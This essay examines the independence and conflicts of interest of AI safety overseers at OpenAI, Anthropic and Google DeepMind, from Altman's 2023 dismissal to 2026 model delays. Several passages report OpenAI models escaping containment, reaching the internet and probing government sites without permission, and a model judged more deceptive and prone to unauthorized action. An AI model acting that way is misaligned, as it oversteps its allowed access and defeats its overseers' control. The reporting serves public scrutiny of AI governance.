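OpenAI has said more about conflicts of interest for outside researchers than for its own directors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, introduced a program in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The announcement has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times between jobs that might conflict. OpenAI hasn't said whether its directors have to observe a cooling-off period,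 and Anthropic evidently didn't require a long one before Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from its trust to its management.

The assessor Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce and its staff take no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each participant and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

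This screening is useful if it keeps out people who own shares in OpenAI or a competitor. But it also lets OpenAI help choose who examines it, and the company's idea of a conflict may differ from the public's. For example, OpenAI has more reason to object to an assessor who is about to join a rival than to one who hopes to join OpenAI.

The SSC can stop a release and assessors can't, so it seems backwards that the public knows more about the conditions for Transluce's staff than about those for D'Angelo, who votes on the committee and owns shares in a supplier. OpenAI could justify screening assessors and setting formal terms for them because they are outsiders who see trade secrets, but that doesn't explain why it keeps its directors' policy private.

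The program could still make the SSC more independent. Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee and will give it the complete findings, including anything OpenAI cuts from the public version. The committee would then have some information that managers hadn't prepared, which it badly needs if it has no staff of its own.

The public will see less, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo's team of six publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed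 free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there is no standard yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them.

Transluce plans to document its working conditions with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test models. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious loopholes. For example, one question is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

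In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, METR assessed Anthropic before its listing while one of the evaluators was discussing a job there. METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure page, so METR disclosed more than the question required, and the case is better evidence against the form than against METR.

His suggestion of a look-back period is persuasive because it would only require people to disclose past jobs, which wouldn't shrink the small pool of experts. If OpenAI applied the same 48 months to the SSC, Christiano would have to report his time as an Anthropic trustee, which ended in 2024, but not his job at OpenAI, which ended in 2021. A good rule would therefore also require people to disclose shares and profit units they kept from older jobs.

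In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement. American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with a tie to a competing product can discuss the recommendations it affects but can't vote on them.

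*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners know that OpenAI might make another offer.

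AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, accepts no cash from leading AI developers or their executives but does take credits for using the developers' models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested funding audits from an industry-wide pool, or a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. Both ideas resemble the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors.

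OpenAI, by contrast, chose Transluce as its assessor but doesn't pay it. This removes the fee as a source of bias, but Transluce could still be biased by the wish to be invited back. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't yet settled the details.

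## How OpenAI's overseers acted under pressure

OpenAI's overseers have dismissed a chief executive, proposed giving up their own control of the company and delayed at least two models. These decisions are better evidence about their independence than a list of shareholdings, because they show how the overseers behaved when a lot of money was at stake. The board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, when its independent members owned no part of OpenAI, but he was reinstated within five days.

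### The board that dismissed Altman

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had nine directors. Reid Hoffman left in March because he also invested in other AI companies, and two others had left by the summer. The remaining six were Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair), Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist) and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Hoffman's departure resolved a conflict of interest but also made it easier to dismiss Altman, because a majority now took four votes and the independent directors needed only Sutskever's.

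Formally, OpenAI's directors had almost complete control. The nonprofit managed the whole business, and no investor had a vote on who sat on its board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he wrote a 52-page document at the board's request. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Sutskever had also discussed Altman's removal at length with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

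Fan and Nguyen give the sequence of events:

1. On November 17, the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. It announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Brockman resigned the same day, and Murati became interim chief executive.
2. By November 18, investors and employees were pressing the board, which reportedly wanted both men back.
3. On November 19, the board instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear.
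4. On November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the two men returned and the board resigned.
5. On November 22, Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

The directors also looked for a way to keep OpenAI going without Altman. Sutskever confirmed in court that they met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "not excited" about the merger.

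### Who stood to lose money

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft had assured the employees of jobs, and its chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay, so their threat to leave was credible.

The employees' shares gave them an obvious reason to want Altman back, but they may also have had other reasons. Many of them admired him, and the board never explained to them in detail why it had dismissed him. In their letter, they accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission and lacking the competence to oversee it. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to describe "an evil coup". Once most colleagues had signed, refusing would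 have been uncomfortable. About 96 percent of employees signed, which leaves too few holdouts to test whether people with more shares were more likely to sign.

Investors had similar mixed motives. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the dismissal "amateur city" and testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had hidden, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. An investor with billions of dollars in a company would want its chief executive back if nobody could explain his dismissal.

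Sutskever was the only one of the four directors with a large stake in OpenAI. He put it at about $5 billion in November 2025, when the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so he owned around 1 percent. The same share at the 2023 price would have been worth:

0.01 × $86 billion = $860 million

Sutskever may have owned a larger share in 2023, before OpenAI issued more stock. He voted to dismiss Altman, but within days he changed his mind, publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and supported Altman's return. According to Calcalistech's account of his testimony, he feared that OpenAI would not survive otherwise. Its collapse would have both cost him a fortune and ended years of his work, so it is unclear from his reversal which mattered more to him. But his stake can't be the whole explanation, because he already had it when he voted to dismiss Altman.

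The three independent directors owned no shares, but they still agreed to Altman's return. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that employees had been hearing that the only options were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. A board responsible for a mission has good reason to avoid losing the staff who carry it out. The rule against equity kept these directors from having a personal stake in the share price, but they depended on employees and investors who had one.

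### What the directors and the outside review said later

The directors have since described a problem of trust more than a dispute about a particular model. Toner testified that "no one single cause" had led to the dismissal, and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Click2Houston (2026) reports. She had said on the podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, for example, and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

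McCauley said she had once been cautiously optimistic about a nonprofit that was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and she and her colleagues came to doubt what Altman told them. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" but that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

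OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

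WilmerHale also had a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for its review, and Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict because they worked for the plants they inspected. Still, the summary of the review doesn't simply vindicate Altman, and its main finding agrees with Toner's sworn testimony two years later.

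If WilmerHale was right, the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 tested whether overseers could remove the person who controlled their information, so it doesn't clearly show whether a board would put safety ahead of profit. It still bears on safety, because a board can't do much to oversee safety if it can't trust what managers tell it about the subject.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team studying the risks of very capable AI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024.

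### The Safety and Security Committee's first months

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI broke up their team, and on May 28 it created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

OpenAI put nine people on the committee, six of whom worked for the company. These were Altman and five technical and policy leaders who worked for him. The other three were outside directors. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes, while the company was already training its next major model. It could only recommend changes to the full board, on which Altman also sat. Altman's conflict of interest came from his job. He held no direct equity in OpenAI, so a rule against owning shares would have let him serve.

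The arrangement lasted less than four months. In September, OpenAI accepted the committee's recommendation to make it an independent board committee. Altman and the other employees left it, Zico Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay launches. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, thought the company was responding to concerns about conflicts of interest.

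Altman was on the committee when it recommended becoming more independent, so he either supported the change or was overruled. Five senators had questioned him about OpenAI's safety practices that July, and the company was about to raise $6.6 billion. A more independent committee could have reassured the senators with no immediate downside for OpenAI, since the committee hadn't yet delayed a model. The committee's record since then is better evidence of its independence than the decision to reform it.

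### The restructuring as a test of the board

In December 2024, OpenAI's board proposed giving up the nonprofit's control of the business. The directors could have refused to do this, since no investor had a vote that could force them, but investors had other ways to apply pressure. Those who had put in the $6.6 billion could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, and SoftBank's later investment also depended partly on the restructuring.

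The board argued that OpenAI needed far more capital to pursue its mission and that investors wanted a conventional company. This was a serious argument, because AI models were becoming much more expensive to train, but it also suited anyone whose outside business would benefit from a bigger OpenAI. No public evidence shows that any director supported the plan for personal gain, and a director with no outside interests might have made the same choice.

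The attorneys general of California and Delaware had no financial stake in OpenAI, but they had some authority to protect. Their power over the business came largely from the charity's control of it, so the December plan would have left them with much less power, as Tyler Whitmer explained to 80,000 Hours. Either could have sued. When OpenAI reversed course in May 2025, its leaders said they had decided after talking to both offices and to civic leaders.

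Other pressures may have helped. Musk was already suing, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest. The board rejected the offer, but the bid made it harder to defend a low price for the charity's stake. Whitmer estimated the stake under the original plan at 10 to 20 percent, and the Foundation eventually received 26 percent. He also credits public campaigning, including his own, with giving the attorneys general the confidence to push back. But only the attorneys general could write the concessions into agreements with the company, and OpenAI's decision to seek their consent suggests that their opposition mattered most.

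The attorneys general did not save the nonprofit's exclusive claim to AGI, so OpenAI can now sell AGI like any other product. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss" for the public.

80,000 Hours read out a listener's argument that the smaller set of powers might work better, because the nonprofit's earlier control had been "illusory in practice". The events of November 2023 give this some support. The old board could legally do almost anything, but its dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed within a week. A committee that only asks for a delay is less likely to provoke a revolt, and attorneys general are now watching. But a board with narrower powers can do less if the company goes wrong in a way that doesn't count as a safety issue.

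The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI after the restructuring, but the board had been willing to give it up. The attorneys general may not provide the same protection when OpenAI releases a model, because it wanted them not to oppose the restructuring but doesn't need their consent for a release.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. He argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, and wanted the defendants to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that he wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs.

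The Foundation might have gained a lot of money if OpenAI had lost. Suppose OpenAI Group had paid the whole $150 billion and the Foundation owned 22.3 percent of the Group. The payment would have reduced the value of the Foundation's shares, but the charity would still have come out ahead by:

$150 billion × (1 − 0.223) = $117 billion

The real gain could have been much smaller, because the company might have been worth far less without its leaders and new structure. The Foundation's directors, nearly all of whom also sat on the Group's board, sided with the company. They may simply have thought Musk was wrong. But directors who served only the charity would have had more reason to take separate legal advice, and Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

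David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about how a nonprofit board should behave. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board couldn't accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought the nonprofit had given up valuable rights in its deals with Microsoft without properly checking what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

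Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000 by then, at $1,500 an hour, so he had a financial tie too. His opinions also depended on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

The jury never settled those facts. It took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The verdict for OpenAI therefore doesn't show that its nonprofit supervised the business properly. The testimony is still useful, because witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers could challenge it.

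### Two formal delays

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC uses its power. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he told the court. He said the committee had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

This is encouraging because the committee acted before the July 2026 security incident made caution popular at OpenAI, and it got what it asked for. Kolter's testimony also helped OpenAI defend itself against the charge that its nonprofit had become powerless, but he was under oath and describing events that could be checked against the company's own records.

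The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. OpenAI's managers might accept a week's wait for one more test without complaint but fight a three-month delay to the main product, because the company could lose customers. The absence of pushback could therefore mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything that would hurt the business much.

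It would also help to know how many models the committee reviewed. Suppose it reviewed 40 and formally delayed two. Two delays might be enough if managers had already held back every weak model before the committee saw them, but if ten of the 40 had serious problems, the committee would have missed most of them. The committee's informal requests for information make this harder to judge, because they could have led to many fixes without a formal delay.

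### What the committee knew in July 2026

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, or whether anyone had told it about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its models. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

Investigating this is a proper job for the SSC, though it could be awkward. If managers had warned the committee beforehand, the investigation should examine how it responded. If they hadn't, the committee needs to find out why, and it may have to rely on those same managers to explain. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish what the committee knew and did, and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon earlier in the year.

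### The training pauses

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that on August 18 the company announced a broader slowdown, pausing work on its most advanced models and moving resources to safety. It had concluded that its Astra models might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, so it required stricter security for work on them. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

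On September 20, another model under test reached the internet without permission. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee who leads part of the company's safety preparation. Carroll wrote that the most capable models would stay switched off "until we have hardened our systems further".

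Managers appear to have made the decision to pause. OpenAI and its staff announced the pause and set the conditions for ending it, and there is no public sign that the SSC ordered it. The committee may have approved the pause or pushed for it privately, but OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, since critics were asking whether its nonprofit was doing its job.

Outside pressure probably mattered too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after saying it was reviewing incidents involving federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were also asking AI companies to slow down, but President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The government had therefore not ordered a pause, though OpenAI's managers had some political cover for one.

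The August restart may be better evidence of how the overseers acted than either pause. If the SSC reviewed the decision, it accepted safeguards that failed 23 days later. That could have been a reasonable mistake, but the committee should be able to explain it. If the SSC didn't review the restart, managers made one of the year's most important safety decisions without the committee meant to oversee such decisions.

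OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, gave employees little guidance on involving the SSC. It made an internal group responsible for judging whether safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had promised to review the policy every year, but as of September it hadn't updated it since April 2025. The policy therefore didn't mention that the SSC now belonged to the nonprofit or that it could halt a release.

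### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but also more likely to act without permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

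Beaumont calls this a delay, while Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones on the same base model. OpenAI would lose some sales in the meantime, but the money it had spent on training would not be entirely wasted.

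The decision still hurt OpenAI commercially. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson doubts the decision was a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of dangerous models.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another serious incident could have damaged the company before its planned stock market listing. AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. OpenAI kept the older GPT-6 Astra on the market, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that the model carried out more unauthorized attacks in simulations than previous OpenAI models. Withdrawing a product that customers already used would have been a much harder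 test of OpenAI's priorities.

The public explanation again came from managers and researchers. Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and argues that governments, not companies, should decide whether such models are safe enough to release. OpenAI's structure already gives that job to the SSC, a committee with a duty to the public, but it's unclear whether the SSC had to act. If managers withdrew the model before its final review, the committee might never have needed to vote.

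| Decision | Who made it, on public evidence | Known role of the SSC | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model delays before May 2026 | the SSC | formally requested both | none known |
| Training pause, late July 2026 | management | overseeing the investigation | publicity after the incident |
| Training pause, September 2026 | management | none known | lawmakers, experts and incidents involving federal websites |
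| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | management, on researchers' advice | none known | the same public concern, and a White House meeting the next day |

### Whether financial ties explain these decisions

OpenAI's record suggests that financial ties are not the main factor in how overseers behave. The independent directors of 2023 owned no shares and gave way in five days, while a committee that includes D'Angelo, who has Cerebras shares and a chatbot business, has delayed models without a conflict. These cases don't show that ties are harmless, because the 2023 board tried to remove a popular chief executive, which is far harder than asking for more time to test a model.

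A better test would compare how committee members with and without financial ties voted on the same model, for example D'Angelo with Paul Nakasone or Nicole Seligman. But OpenAI hasn't published individual votes, recusals, or the dates of the two formal delays. Both delays may have come before OpenAI signed its contract with Cerebras, so they may not show how D'Angelo votes when the value of his shares depends heavily on OpenAI.

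Outsiders also hear about a biased sample of cases. Delays eventually come up in court or in press releases. But if a member had doubts about a model and kept quiet after considering what a delay would cost, OpenAI would release the model on time and outsiders wouldn't know. Most of the harm from financial ties would occur in cases like this.

The decisions of September 2026 don't help much either, because OpenAI had financial reasons both to release and to wait. The most informative case would be one where managers wanted to release a profitable model, the safety evidence was ambiguous and the SSC refused. One of Kolter's two delays may have been such a case. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the dates, the length of each delay and the committee's reasons, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

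## How overseers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI acted under pressure

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally delayed at least two models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can't order a delay, so its record consists of the directors it has elected, the advice it has given and the changes it has accepted to its own powers. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has an overseer who is financially separate from its owner. Google once promised DeepMind an ethics board, and xAI started as a public benefit corporation (PBC), but neither arrangement lasted.

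### Seats that the trust was slow to fill

From 2023, the trust could elect one director, and it gained more seats over the next three years. It usually took a long time to fill them.

| Seat | Trust could fill it from | Director | Joined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | Jay Kreps | May 2024 | at least 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell | February 2026 | 15 months |
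| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | 2 months |

Anthropic didn't say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment, but loops lists him among the trust's directors.

The trust was entitled to a majority of the board from November 2024 but didn't have one until Narasimhan joined 17 months later. This was still ahead of Anthropic's own deadline of autumn 2027. Kreps resigned 38 days after Narasimhan joined, which left the board evenly split. His seat was still empty in late October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

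The delays probably happened because the trustees were busy. Jason Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, so the others, who had demanding jobs elsewhere, had to find new trustees as well as new directors. Financial interest doesn't explain the delays well, because the trustees own no shares and gained nothing from an empty seat, though people with no stake in a company may feel less urgency about running it.

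All four directors are current or former senior executives of large companies. Kreps replaced Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, so the trust's first appointment reduced the board's expertise in AI safety.

### Dropping the promise to pause

The empty seats mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main rules for dangerous models. According to Semafor, the old policy committed the company to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped that commitment and made the rules more flexible.

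Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This could well be true, but an AI company will nearly always have a competitor blazing ahead, and a promise to pause that lapses whenever rivals continue will apply only when pausing puts the company at little competitive disadvantage.

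Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky argued for the change. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and he thinks making them so specific was a mistake. He spent years funding work on AI risk before joining the company, so he may have reached his view on its merits. But he is married to Daniela Amodei, so his household had a very large financial interest in the decision. She and her brother were also two of the directors who would vote on it.

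Under the old policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes. Neither the trustees nor Anthropic have said what the trust advised, and no trustee objected publicly. The trust had elected three of the six directors then on the board, including Liddell, who had joined 11 days earlier. If the chief executive could already break ties, as he could in October, those three directors couldn't have blocked the change even by voting together.

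The new policy gave the trust a role in some decisions about marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's model adds to the risk from other companies' models. Suppose rivals' models create a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and Anthropic's next model would raise it to 4.2 percent. Anthropic might decide to go ahead despite the alarming overall risk, because the marginal risk is only 0.2 percentage points. If five companies each added that much for the same reason, they would together raise the risk by a full percentage point.

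According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, both the board and the trust must approve any decision by Anthropic to proceed that rests partly on this reasoning. This is the closest thing the trustees have to a veto over a model. It is weaker than a power in the company's charter because the board can rewrite the policy. The trustees would also have to rely heavily on Anthropic's own risk assessment. There is no public case of the trust refusing approval.

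### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment during a dispute with the US Defense Department, as Firstpost notes. Its contract with the department was worth up to $200 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

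Dario Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's terms on February 26. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would restrict its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in March and won an early order against part of the government's action.

The contract itself was small. Even if Anthropic would have received the full $200 million in 2026, that is tiny compared with its revenue for the first nine months of the year:

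$200 million ÷ $33.2 billion = 0.6 percent

The label was a much bigger threat. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in revenue that year. The danger hadn't entirely passed by October, when *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) listed Anthropic's relationship with Trump among the main points of the company's registration statement.

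This is the clearest case of Anthropic risking a lot of money on principle, and management made the decision. No public evidence shows that the trust or its directors had to push for it. Amodei accepted the risk although he had more to lose than any trustee. Richard Fontaine, one of the trustees, might have had a reason to prefer a compromise, since his think tank lists defense contractors and US government agencies among its donors, but nothing suggests that he argued for one.

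Refusing also had commercial benefits. Many of Anthropic's employees would have hated the Pentagon's terms, and some could have left for a competitor if the company had accepted them. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, but Amodei couldn't have counted on that publicity, and it would have done little to make up for losing billions of dollars in sales.

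### The limited release of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access only to a few dozen organizations so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially judged Mythos too dangerous to release, then made a model of the same class generally available on June 9.

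Anthropic hasn't said how much the delay cost, but its revenue gives a rough idea. It earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $127 million a day. If a general release would have raised revenue by a tenth over those 63 days, the company gave up:

63 × $127 million × 0.10 = $800 million

The true figure could be much lower. Mythos was expensive to run and Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so it might not have been able to serve many more customers. Withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and a serious cyberattack by someone using Mythos could have cost the company far more than it lost by waiting.

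Trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release, which is the best sign that they do more than elect directors. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) also reports that they often attend board meetings and advise on safety. But management wanted to limit the release too, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees persuaded undecided executives or supported a decision already made. The outcome of a case in which the trustees recommended a delay that management opposed would be more informative.

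### The founders' voting share

By August 2026, as Anthropic prepared for its listing, it was planning to balance the trust's powers with new voting rights for its seven founders, Weinberg and Pau reported. It asked shareholders to approve those rights in September, according to The Information.

The trust had three members left after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic's management in August, and Kreps's seat on the board was empty. Cuéllar presumably discussed the job with Anthropic while he was still a trustee, around the time the company was preparing the founders' voting rights. There is no evidence that he took part in talks about those rights.

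The founders' share mainly took influence away from public shareholders. The trust also lost some influence, because a new rule limits its control over one of its four directors, the "designated" one. According to 凤凰网, if the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on this committee.

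If the designated director sides with management on a dangerous model and the trust wants to replace him, the committee can refuse. Employees, many of whom own Anthropic stock, then decide whether he stays. The trust can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors on its own, so it no longer fully controls a majority of the board. The rule has a defensible purpose, because it stops a few trustees from taking over the company without any support inside it.

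The trust might have been able to block these changes. If the 2024 charter's 75 percent rule for changing the trust's provisions still applied and counted only sitting directors, the board of six would have needed:

6 × 0.75 = 4.5, so five votes

Only three directors came from outside the trust, so at least two of the trust's three directors would have had to agree. They could have had good reasons to agree, because strong founders protect the trust from outside shareholders, who might be less patient with it, and the trust might have received other protections in return. The unpublished voting agreement could also have already limited the trust's choices. Neither side has described the negotiation, so the public doesn't know whether the trustees bargained hard, agreed readily or had little say.

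### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark had signed it, along with safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and cited the company's decision to drop the pause commitment.

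Anthropic's own filing supports part of this accusation. Mowshowitz found in it that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. In response to the demand that it slow down, Anthropic says in the filing that it is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for competitors, but that it would take other steps to slow development only if the whole industry did. It made much the same argument in February.

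The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether one company's restraint would make the world safer. Anthropic's position is reasonable if a careful company's pause would only let a careless one take the lead. But if a pause would pressure governments and other companies to act, as the critics hope, Anthropic has given up one of its most valuable tools. The trust exists partly to judge such questions without a financial interest in the answer, so its reasons for supporting or opposing the policy would have been useful to hear.

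### Google DeepMind's ethics boards

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders asked for a ban on military uses of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google agreed but never published the board's membership. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2015 meeting at SpaceX attended by Elon Musk, whom Google had invited to help oversee DeepMind. Later that year, Musk helped found OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind.

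DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to gain legal autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist, because it needed Google's permission to become independent and would have needed Google's money to survive afterward. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year.

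Google had an ordinary business reason to refuse. It had funded the lab for seven years, and giving up control of the results would have been hard to justify to Alphabet's shareholders. No outside overseer could weigh that interest against the public's. According to the Journal, an ethics council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead.

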